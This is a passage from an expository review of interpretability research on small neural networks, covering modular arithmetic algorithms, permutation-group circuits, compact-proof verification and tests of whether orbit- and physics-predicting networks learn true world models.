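The similarity score is evidence against the Clock, but it is weaker than it appears. A network with fixed attention does little more than add the two embeddings before they reach the MLP, so much of the symmetry comes from the network's design. Zhong and colleagues themselves treat distance irrelevance as the deciding measure.

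In their most direct comparison, they cut the embeddings down to a single circle, leaving the network only one frequency. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in all the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. This network's accuracy fell to 33% overall, and to zero for pairs of numbers with certain differences, because their midpoint is too close to the centre to give a usable direction. The full network avoids this problem by using several circles, since pairs that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

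This makes the Clock hard to recognise from a network's scores alone. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, investigated why some supposed Pizza networks produce scores closer to the Clock's, and found that these networks also use frequencies at twice their main ones, which help most when the main ones are weak. For 3 + 6, for example, the Pizza's extra factor is 0.22 at *k* = 1 but 0.90 at *k* = 2. A network can therefore average its inputs at every frequency and still produce total scores that depend only weakly on the difference between those inputs.

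### One geometry, or one template

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm. They grouped all the neurons with the same frequency, instead of examining neurons one at a time, and studied the shape those neurons' inputs trace out as *a* and *b* vary.

Earlier work had found that the input to a neuron in this layer is close to

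cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′),

where the phases φ and φ′ differ from neuron to neuron. If φ = φ′ in every neuron, two numbers are enough to describe the whole group's inputs: cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint (times two), and they fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the group needs four numbers, and the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock's combined angle would instead trace a circle, which neither case allows.

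The phases almost always matched, whether the network's attention was fixed or learned. Two models published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type, both showed the disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases in the two types had very similar distributions. Only a design that fed the network the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, gave the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

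This is good evidence against the idea that attention has already added the angles before the MLP receives them. It is weaker evidence against the original account, because Nanda and colleagues mainly measured the neurons' outputs and the final scores, and attributed the multiplication to attention and the MLP together. Two networks can also process the same disc differently, and the large gap in distance irrelevance shows that the two types differed in their final scores.

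In May 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had made a broader proposal. It compares these networks' computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. If *c* is a whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to an evenly spaced set of numbers, called a *coset*, and the two sets share only one member.

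A prime such as 7 or 113 has no smaller factors, so it has no exact cosets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues replace them with *approximate cosets*, groups of numbers that lie next to each other on the circle for a given frequency. In the table for 3 + 6, candidates 1, 2 and 3 have positive scores at *k* = 1, and candidates 2, 5 and 6 have positive scores at *k* = 2, so only 2 is in both groups.

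They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks *m* frequencies at random for numbers modulo *n*, the right answer leads every other by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For *n* = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. The required number grows only logarithmically with *n*, as did the number of frequencies in the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained.

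The Clock and the Pizza both fit this description, because it does not specify how a network computes its cosines. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. They have a good case that these networks share a template. But the template does not predict whether scores depend on *a* − *b*, so it cannot replace the more detailed accounts.

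### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over permutations, the possible rearrangements of a set of items. Five items have 120 permutations, and carrying out two in a row gives one of the same 120, called their product. These permutations form S₅, an example of a *group*, which is a set with an operation that resembles addition in some ways, including that every element can be undone. In S₅, unlike in addition, the order matters. A network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to output their product *ab*.

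Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this by multiplying matrices. A *representation* ρ assigns each permutation a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. On their account the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by

tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, as they do when *c* = *ab*. The Clock is a special case. Numbers modulo *p* correspond to two-by-two rotation matrices, and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

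In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The "sign" representation is a single number recording whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices. Replacing the network's scores with an approximation built from these two representations cut its loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also reported extracting the matrix of the product from the neurons' activations. Other networks used other sets of representations, which the researchers took as evidence that networks share a general method but not its details.

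Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their networks, nearly every neuron received one of only a few values from each input, depending on which coset the permutation belonged to. A typical coset contains all the permutations that send a particular item to a particular place.

Suppose a neuron tests whether a product of two permutations sends item 1 to place 5. The product does this if the first permutation sends item 1 to some intermediate place and the second sends whatever is there to place 5. Each intermediate place has a value of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The neuron receives the value of the place where the first permutation sends item 1, plus the negative of the value of the place that the second sends to place 5. These cancel exactly when the two places match, so a nonzero total means that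 the product sends item 1 somewhere else. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of item and place, identify any permutation of five items.

Stander and colleagues supported this with interventions on 128 networks. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which prevents the cancellation, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs, which preserves it. The networks' neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero, so each neuron misses half of the nonzero totals. When Stander and colleagues made the neurons respond to the absolute value of the total instead, the loss fell. The coset account predicts this improvement, and they saw no reason for it on the matrix account. Apart from the one-number sign representation, they found no matrices in the weights and no evidence that the network multiplied any.

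A network's scores cannot show which of these accounts is right. For the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one. The matrix score for *c* is therefore the number of items that *c* and *ab* send to the same place, minus one. On the coset account, the score reflects how many cosets contain both *c* and *ab*, which for cosets of this type is also the number of items they send to the same place. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this relationship.

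Even the activations are ambiguous. The answers to the 25 tests, arranged in a five-by-five grid with a 1 wherever the product sends a given item to a given place, form a matrix that represents the permutation. The standard representation is this matrix with one redundant dimension removed. Activations that encode one therefore encode the other, since a weighted sum converts between them, so extracting the matrix does not show that the network computed it by multiplying matrices.

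The accounts still differ about the intermediate steps, and they don't always group neurons the same way. Stander and colleagues found that the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81%. The correlation was about zero between neurons for different but related cosets, which often share a representation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the standard representation, each permutation's matrix shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The value a neuron receives from an input depends on where the permutation moves one of these vectors. The vector can move to only five positions, so the value is constant on cosets. The value is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, so the representation appears in the weights.

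A complete circuit of this kind needs one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the standard representation of S₅, which has five vectors, needs 25 neurons. A second four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons. This would explain why networks learn the standard representation much more often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the two representations have the same dimension.

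Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be right, and got results in the same direction. The interventions are therefore only weak evidence for that account.

### Measuring an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that scores an explanation higher the more of the network it accounts for. They used *compact proofs*, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input.

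A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

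The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation gives an idealised network that differs too much from the real one, so the verifier can guarantee little or nothing. Researchers judge an explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real accuracy, and by how much faster the verifier is than running the network on every input. The steps of the verifier's calculation can be converted automatically into a formal proof, and a faster calculation gives a shorter proof.

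The Clock's scores depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*, so the verifier can calculate the right answer's lead over the next-best answer once instead of for every sum. With *p* = 7 and frequencies 1 and 2, the lead is 1.60 in all 49 sums. If differences between the real and idealised networks cannot reduce that lead by 1.60 or more, the real network makes no mistakes. The Pizza's lead also depends on *a* − *b*, so the verifier has to calculate it for several cases.

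Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Running every input through a network took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. A verifier using their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100. Many of the failures showed how a network departed from the explanation. In some networks, a vector that should have been the same for all neurons in a circuit varied between them, and in others, some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had described. Those properties describe individual neurons and do not determine how the neurons work together.

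The verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it, so this result does not refute the coset account. The account leaves many weights unspecified, and the verifier has to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues also warn that turning an informal explanation into a verifier takes judgement, so a better verifier might have guaranteed more with the same explanation.

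Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the Pizza algorithm. The original work had shown that the MLP doubles the midpoint's angle, but only by running every input and looking at the result. To explain how the MLP does this, Yip and colleagues compared the phase φ in each neuron's input with the phase of that neuron's effect on the scores, which was almost exactly 2φ. The phases were also spread fairly evenly around the circle.

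Leaving out the factor for the midpoint's length, the neurons at one frequency contribute approximately

Σᵢ *v*ᵢ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(*wc* + 2φᵢ)

to the score of *c*, where *v*ᵢ is a positive weight. This has the form of a sum that students use to estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with *v*ᵢ as its width and the rest of the term as its height. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches the integral

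∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)),

taken over a full circle. The angle doubles because cutting off the negative half of a cosine wave introduces a wave at twice its frequency, and the integral picks out that wave.

This explanation makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the error without running the network. The difference between the rectangles and the true area depends on the rectangles' width and the curve's slope, which has a known maximum. Calculating the limit takes time that grows with the number of neurons plus *p*, whereas the number of input pairs grows with *p*². The limits were informative because they were smaller than the quantity the neurons were estimating. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 networks.

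### Multiplication in the wrong order

All of this depends on finding the frequencies, which researchers do with a Fourier transform, a method that breaks a list of numbers into waves. The transform gives a few clear peaks for the embeddings of a network trained on addition. Networks trained on modular multiplication also generalise, but earlier studies found that their embeddings used all frequencies about equally, which suggested a different and messier algorithm.

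*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, June 2026) showed that the mess came from the order of the list. When *p* is prime, every number from 1 to *p* − 1 is a power, modulo *p*, of a single well-chosen number. The exponent is the number's *discrete logarithm*, and multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 3 = 3¹ and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁴, which is 4. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7.

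Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, with the same design and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. A Fourier transform of the embeddings in ordinary order (1, 2, 3, ...) showed no key frequencies, but sorting them by discrete logarithm first revealed four. A measure of how concentrated the frequencies are, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. The number of neurons that responded mainly to a single frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512.

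The likely explanation is that the network runs something like the Clock on the exponents. Nguyen found the pattern in about 80% of training runs for *p* = 113, and also found it for ten different primes. The evidence so far consists of patterns in the weights and activations. It does not include the kind of ablations that tested the Clock for addition, and it does not show whether the network adds the exponents by the Clock or the Pizza.

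The researchers' description had obscured a simple code, as the black and white labels did in Othello. Here, knowing the mathematics of the task was enough to suggest a better description.

The trick with exponents needs every number to have an inverse, which fails when *p* is not prime. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so multiplying by 3 cannot be undone. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, suggest that networks handle this by dividing the numbers into classes according to the factors they share with the modulus. For suitable moduli, each class forms a group with its own inverses and frequencies. In a network trained on multiplication modulo 165, they found that, in each class large enough to analyse, a small share of the available frequencies accounted for over 94% of the variation in the embeddings.

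### What running every input can decide

Checking every input shows whether a network always gives the right answer and whether a proposed formula matches its scores. It can also rule out a description, as it did with the Clock for networks with fixed attention. Nobody could check every input for a language model's arithmetic, because people can phrase a sum in endless ways.

Different descriptions of a network can fit its outputs equally well. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, gives an example from networks with one layer of neurons, trained on addition modulo 97. Earlier work had described the input weights in such networks as cosine waves, but Swaroop found them closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. Replacing the weights with ideal waves of either shape left accuracy above 99.9%, so finding out which description was right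 required examining the weights directly.

Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong. They scored 0.4% on new sums, but 95.8% after the same replacement, with square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs. The networks had evidently learned much of a correct algorithm, but their other weights override it. A readout that described them as adding correctly would therefore be unfaithful to the networks, even though it described addition accurately. When an idealised version outperforms the original, that is a sign that the researcher has found something real, but also a reason for caution.

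Some of the remaining choices are matters of convenience. The powers of 5 also run through all the nonzero numbers modulo 7, and using them instead of the powers of 3 would only renumber the frequencies. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and the Pizza differ in how much detail they include, and both can be faithful to the same network. The dispute between matrices and cosets is also partly about convenience, since each can be calculated from the other in the cases that matter most for S₅.

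Researchers can still examine the intermediate steps of the computation to determine whether the neurons multiply matrices or cancel matching values. Wu and colleagues' account is the strongest candidate because it specifies how the neurons combine, explains which representations networks tend to learn, and supports a proof. But it covers only about half of the networks they trained, even though every weight and input was available.

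## Planetary orbits and the test of adapting to a new task

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. An astronomer who has fitted the ellipse to past observations can predict where the planet will be years ahead. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force,

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For a single planet's orbit, Newton's law gives the same predictions as the ellipse. But it also answers questions that the ellipse leaves open, such as how hard the Sun pulls on the planet or how a cannonball falls.

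A network that predicts orbits might have learned something like Kepler's model or something like Newton's, and we can't tell which from its predictions alone. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave networks new tasks and studied how they generalised. Their test does not examine the network's internals, unlike the probes and edits in the Othello studies.

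### Learning from a hundred examples

A small data set never settles the answers for inputs outside it, so every learner has to extrapolate. The kinds of answers it tends towards are its *inductive bias*. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned the true states of a world should extrapolate by state. Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

1. Researchers choose the states to test for, such as the positions in Othello.
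2. They invent a task in which the answer depends only on the state, for example by flipping a coin to label each position 0 or 1. They draw about 100 labelled examples.
3. They fine-tune the trained network on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. They record its predictions for other inputs.
5. They start again from the original network with a new task, 100 times in all, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

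When the number of states is finite, two scores summarise the comparison. *R-IB* (for respecting state) is how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction. *D-IB* (for distinguishing state) is how often two inputs with different states get different predictions.

Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line with five positions and can move left, move right or stay at each step. Two of the sequences below lead to position 2 and two to position 3. The table shows a network's predictions after fine-tuning on four tasks.

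| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | Right (2) | Right, right, left (2) | Right, right (3) | Right, right, stay (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only mistake is the last prediction in the second row. Each task has two pairs with the same state, and the predictions match in seven of the eight pairs, so R-IB is 0.875. Each task also has four pairs with different states, and the predictions differ in six of the 16, so D-IB is 0.375. A perfect learner would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, since the two positions share a label in half the tasks. A network that ignored its input would score 1 and 0, so the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

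The states of a solar system are continuous, so two inputs almost never have exactly the same state. The researchers instead measure how far apart the network's predictions for two inputs are, averaged over the tasks. They compare this distance with the one for an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state and learns the same tasks. If the oracle's predictions for two inputs are similar, the network's should be too.

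### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They left out the planets' pull on one another. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones, spaced a week or six months apart. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

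The network did poorly on the inductive bias probe, whose tasks were linear functions of the true state (the two masses and the planet's relative position and velocity). After fine-tuning, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They first used the planets of our own solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points, and the predicted forces were poor. Next they used 9,000 simulated systems, along with two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems, and asked only for the strength of the force. To see what law the predictions followed, they applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions:

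| Source | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so neither the regression nor a shortage of points caused the failure.

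Vafa and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The samples were random draws from one network's predictions, so the formulas may be five bad fits to the same inaccurate numbers. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the second formula gives practically the same force for every planet and is hardly a law. The table is good evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence of what they follow instead.

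The study also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The masses do not change within a system, so a model that recognised the inverse-square law could have calculated every missing value from a single known one. The models evidently did not recognise the law in unlabelled numbers, although it was surely in their training data.

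### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the walker on a line and to Othello. They trained five types of network on each. All five always predicted a legal move on the line, and did so at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. The table gives the rescaled scores for three of the five types, and for untrained networks given the same fine-tuning.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
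|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (recurrent), untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (recurrent), trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent), untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent), trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line, the networks did well with two or three positions and worse as the number grew to five. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not raise either of the transformer's scores.

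One possible explanation is that the networks group states by their legal next moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three moves, so a network can predict the next move without telling them apart. To test this, the researchers split D-IB by whether states had the same legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones. The score for states with the same legal moves was lower for all five networks in both worlds. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often still had the right set of legal moves.

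This tendency is real, but it explains little of the low Othello score. The transformer's D-IB was 0.624 over all pairs and almost the same for pairs of boards with different legal moves, so the transformer was failing to separate those boards too.

A network with an accurate board could still have a low D-IB, because it might reasonably treat two positions that differ by one disc as similar, while the coin flips give them unrelated labels. The Othello test used only the first ten moves of the game, in different orders, so many of its boards probably were similar. The R-IB of 0.70 is harder to reconcile with an accurate board, because identical boards should get identical predictions.

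On more natural tasks, training on Othello helped a great deal. The trained transformer identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained one. It had learned something useful about the board that the probe's results did not reflect.

### Two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how its designers set it up, and proposes three changes.

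*Spatial smoothness* means that the network should receive nearby places as similar inputs. The original network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn from data that they are close together. In the published network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. (The network may have stored them more precisely in a nonlinear form, given how well it predicted.) In smaller experiments on sine waves, the error followed

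1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *D*⁻¹·¹⁵ *V*¹·³³,

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using the coordinates themselves as inputs.

*Spatial stability* addresses a drawback of continuous coordinates. When a network predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions, small errors in the coordinates build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every data set size. Without noise, they could do worse, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred tokens.

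*Temporal locality* means that the next position should depend only on the recent past. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + Δ*t*² **a**ₜ,

where **r**ₜ is the position at step *t* and **a**ₜ is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone who knows the force law needs only the last two positions. Liu and colleagues trained networks that could see either two or 100 past positions, and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantities: the force, and the parameters of the ellipse (the lengths of its axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is).

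| Positions the network can see | *R*² for force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian one predicted better, which they attribute to its greater robustness to noise.

The probes are weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Rearranging the formula above gives **a**ₜ ≈ (**r**ₜ₊₁ − 2**r**ₜ + **r**ₜ₋₁)/Δ*t*², a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output. A linear probe could therefore read the components of the force from any accurate network that keeps both inputs in its activations, even if the network never computes a force. This shortcut would not give the force's strength, which Liu and colleagues also decoded. A better test would be to edit the force inside the network and check whether the planet's path bends accordingly.

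Linear probes can even succeed on networks that have learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed points in a square through random networks, and linear probes recovered the points' coordinates almost perfectly once the networks were about 100 units wide. They suggest also running the probe in reverse, to measure how much of the variation in the activations the coordinates explain. In networks with 1,024 units, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variation in random networks and 78% or 99% in trained ones, depending on whether training penalised large weights.

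The remedy also depends on a simplification. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, every star had the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the original experiment, the stars' masses varied tenfold. Two positions are not enough to determine how strongly a star pulls on its planet, so a network given only two could not have predicted those orbits well.

Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs no more. Oh and Jin's objection to building assumptions into a model applies here, because researchers in a field with unknown laws would not know which context length to choose.

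### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Another reply is that fine-tuning changes the network that researchers are trying to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force in new systems:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
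| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance from the star became harder to decode, but mass did not. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the physics and that fine-tuning erased it.

The comparison is flawed because the methods apparently used different training data. Every star in the fine-tuning set had exactly one solar mass, while the linear probe was trained on examples like those in the network's original training, with many different masses. Some of the damage may therefore come from the narrow data. But narrow data cannot explain the five strange laws, since the fine-tuning for those used 9,000 systems with varied stars. The unchanged network did not yield a clean version of Newton's law either, as the best formula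 was 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover sine term.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of supernovae, Internò and colleagues found that their networks predicted poorly and that linear probes could barely recover the gas's internal energy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation with the true energy was 0.71, because the network had learned about the energy during fine-tuning.

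*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives evidence that a network can keep a good internal map that still doesn't help it with new material. A network learned seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two of them, and formed an accurate world map without seeing coordinates. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one task at a time. The network could use the new cities in the other tasks if it had learned about them through angles, but not if it had learned about them through distances.

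A poor result on the inductive bias probe therefore reflects both the network and the fine-tuning procedure, so it does not reliably show what the network represented before fine-tuning. The combined effect may be what matters to someone who plans to adapt a network to new tasks, and Vafa and colleagues present their test as one of how a model learns, not of what it stores.

### Kepler's model is also true

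Even if a readout showed beyond doubt that a network fits ellipses, whether its model of the world is true would depend on whether a correct description is enough or an explanation is required. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so they moved along exact ellipses. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network that fits ellipses has therefore learned a true description of these orbits, though not an explanation of them.

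Nothing in such data favours Newton's account over Kepler's. Their predictions would differ if a second planet passed close by or a spacecraft fired its engine, but the training data contained no such events. This is a real example of Oh and Jin's puzzle about two models that give the same output for every input.

A Keplerian network might also fail the force test while containing all the information it needs. If an orbit has a semi-major axis *a* and a period *T*, the planet's acceleration is

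(4π²*a*³/*T*²)/*r*².

A network would have to learn this conversion from examples during fine-tuning, so one might expect poor force predictions even from one that had learned Kepler's model well.

A test that required dynamics instead of geometry would still have several right answers. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained networks on textbook problems in mechanics and found that they converged on one of two standard descriptions. The Hamiltonian description usually starts from a system's total energy, and the Lagrangian one from the difference between its kinetic and potential energy. Both give the same motion. The Lagrangian description generalised better, but only on non-standard problems.

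### Three ways to move a spring

When several methods would give good predictions, researchers can compare them as rival accounts of the network's mechanism. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, did this for a weight bouncing on a spring. They trained 25 small transformers to predict its next position *x* and velocity *v* from earlier ones. Without friction, the spring's behaviour depends only on its frequency ω, and a two-by-two matrix *A* turns the current (*x*, *v*) into its rate of change. The researchers considered three numerical methods for moving forward by a time step Δ*t*:

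- The *linear multistep* method combines several earlier states with their rates of change, and needs *A*Δ*t*.
- The *Taylor expansion* multiplies the current state by 1 + *A*Δ*t* + (*A*Δ*t*)²/2 + ..., stopping after a few terms. It needs the powers of *A*Δ*t*.
- The *matrix exponential* is what the Taylor expansion becomes with infinitely many terms. It multiplies the current state by a single matrix, *e*^(*A*Δ*t*), and is exact.

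A network that uses one of these methods should represent the quantity that the method needs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for each quantity in four ways:

| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a linear probe decodes the quantity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between decoding and the network's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of variation in activations that the quantity explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
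| Share of networks that still work after an edit | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The third test is a probe run in reverse, like the one Kutluozen and colleagues later proposed. For the fourth test, the researchers replaced a network's activations with ones rebuilt from the quantity alone and counted how many networks still predicted better than guessing the average. They also rebuilt activations with a different Δ*t* to see whether the network would predict as if the time steps had changed. This worked best with the matrix exponential.

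The other two methods probably score as well as they do because their quantities are mathematically related to the exponential. When the researchers built artificial activations from the exponential alone, the multistep and Taylor methods scored about as well on the first and third tests as they had on the real networks. Training would also have favored the exact method, because time steps in the data lasted up to a full period and the approximations would often have failed badly. For example, after half a period, a weight released from rest at *x* should be at −*x*, but a Taylor expansion up to the third power puts it at about −3.9*x*.

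The choice between methods is still not completely settled. For a single step, the textbook solution and multiplication by *e*^(*A*Δ*t*) are the same calculation, since both give the next position as *x* cos(ωΔ*t*) + (*v*/ω) sin(ωΔ*t*). Kantamneni and colleagues think a transformer is unlikely to use the textbook solution, but their tests could distinguish the two methods only if they examined how the network computes the entries of the matrix.

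With friction, the evidence for all three methods was much weaker. The matrix exponential explained only 16% of the variation in the activations, and the three methods together explained less than a quarter. Yet networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down also predicted the motion of springs with too much friction to oscillate, which follow a different textbook formula. The networks had apparently learned something that applies to both kinds of spring, possibly a method outside the three candidates.

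## Why accurate prediction need not require the true state

A network can predict orbits well without yielding Newton's forces, perhaps because good predictions don't require them. *Computational mechanics*, a mathematical theory of prediction, specifies which facts about the past an ideal predictor has to keep.

Its central idea is the *causal state*. Two histories, such as two lists of Othello moves, belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

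P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that predictions from the causal state are as good as predictions from the whole history, and that no other summary that predicts as well takes less memory. They write that causal states "record every difference (about the past) that makes a difference ...".

### Facts that a predictor can drop

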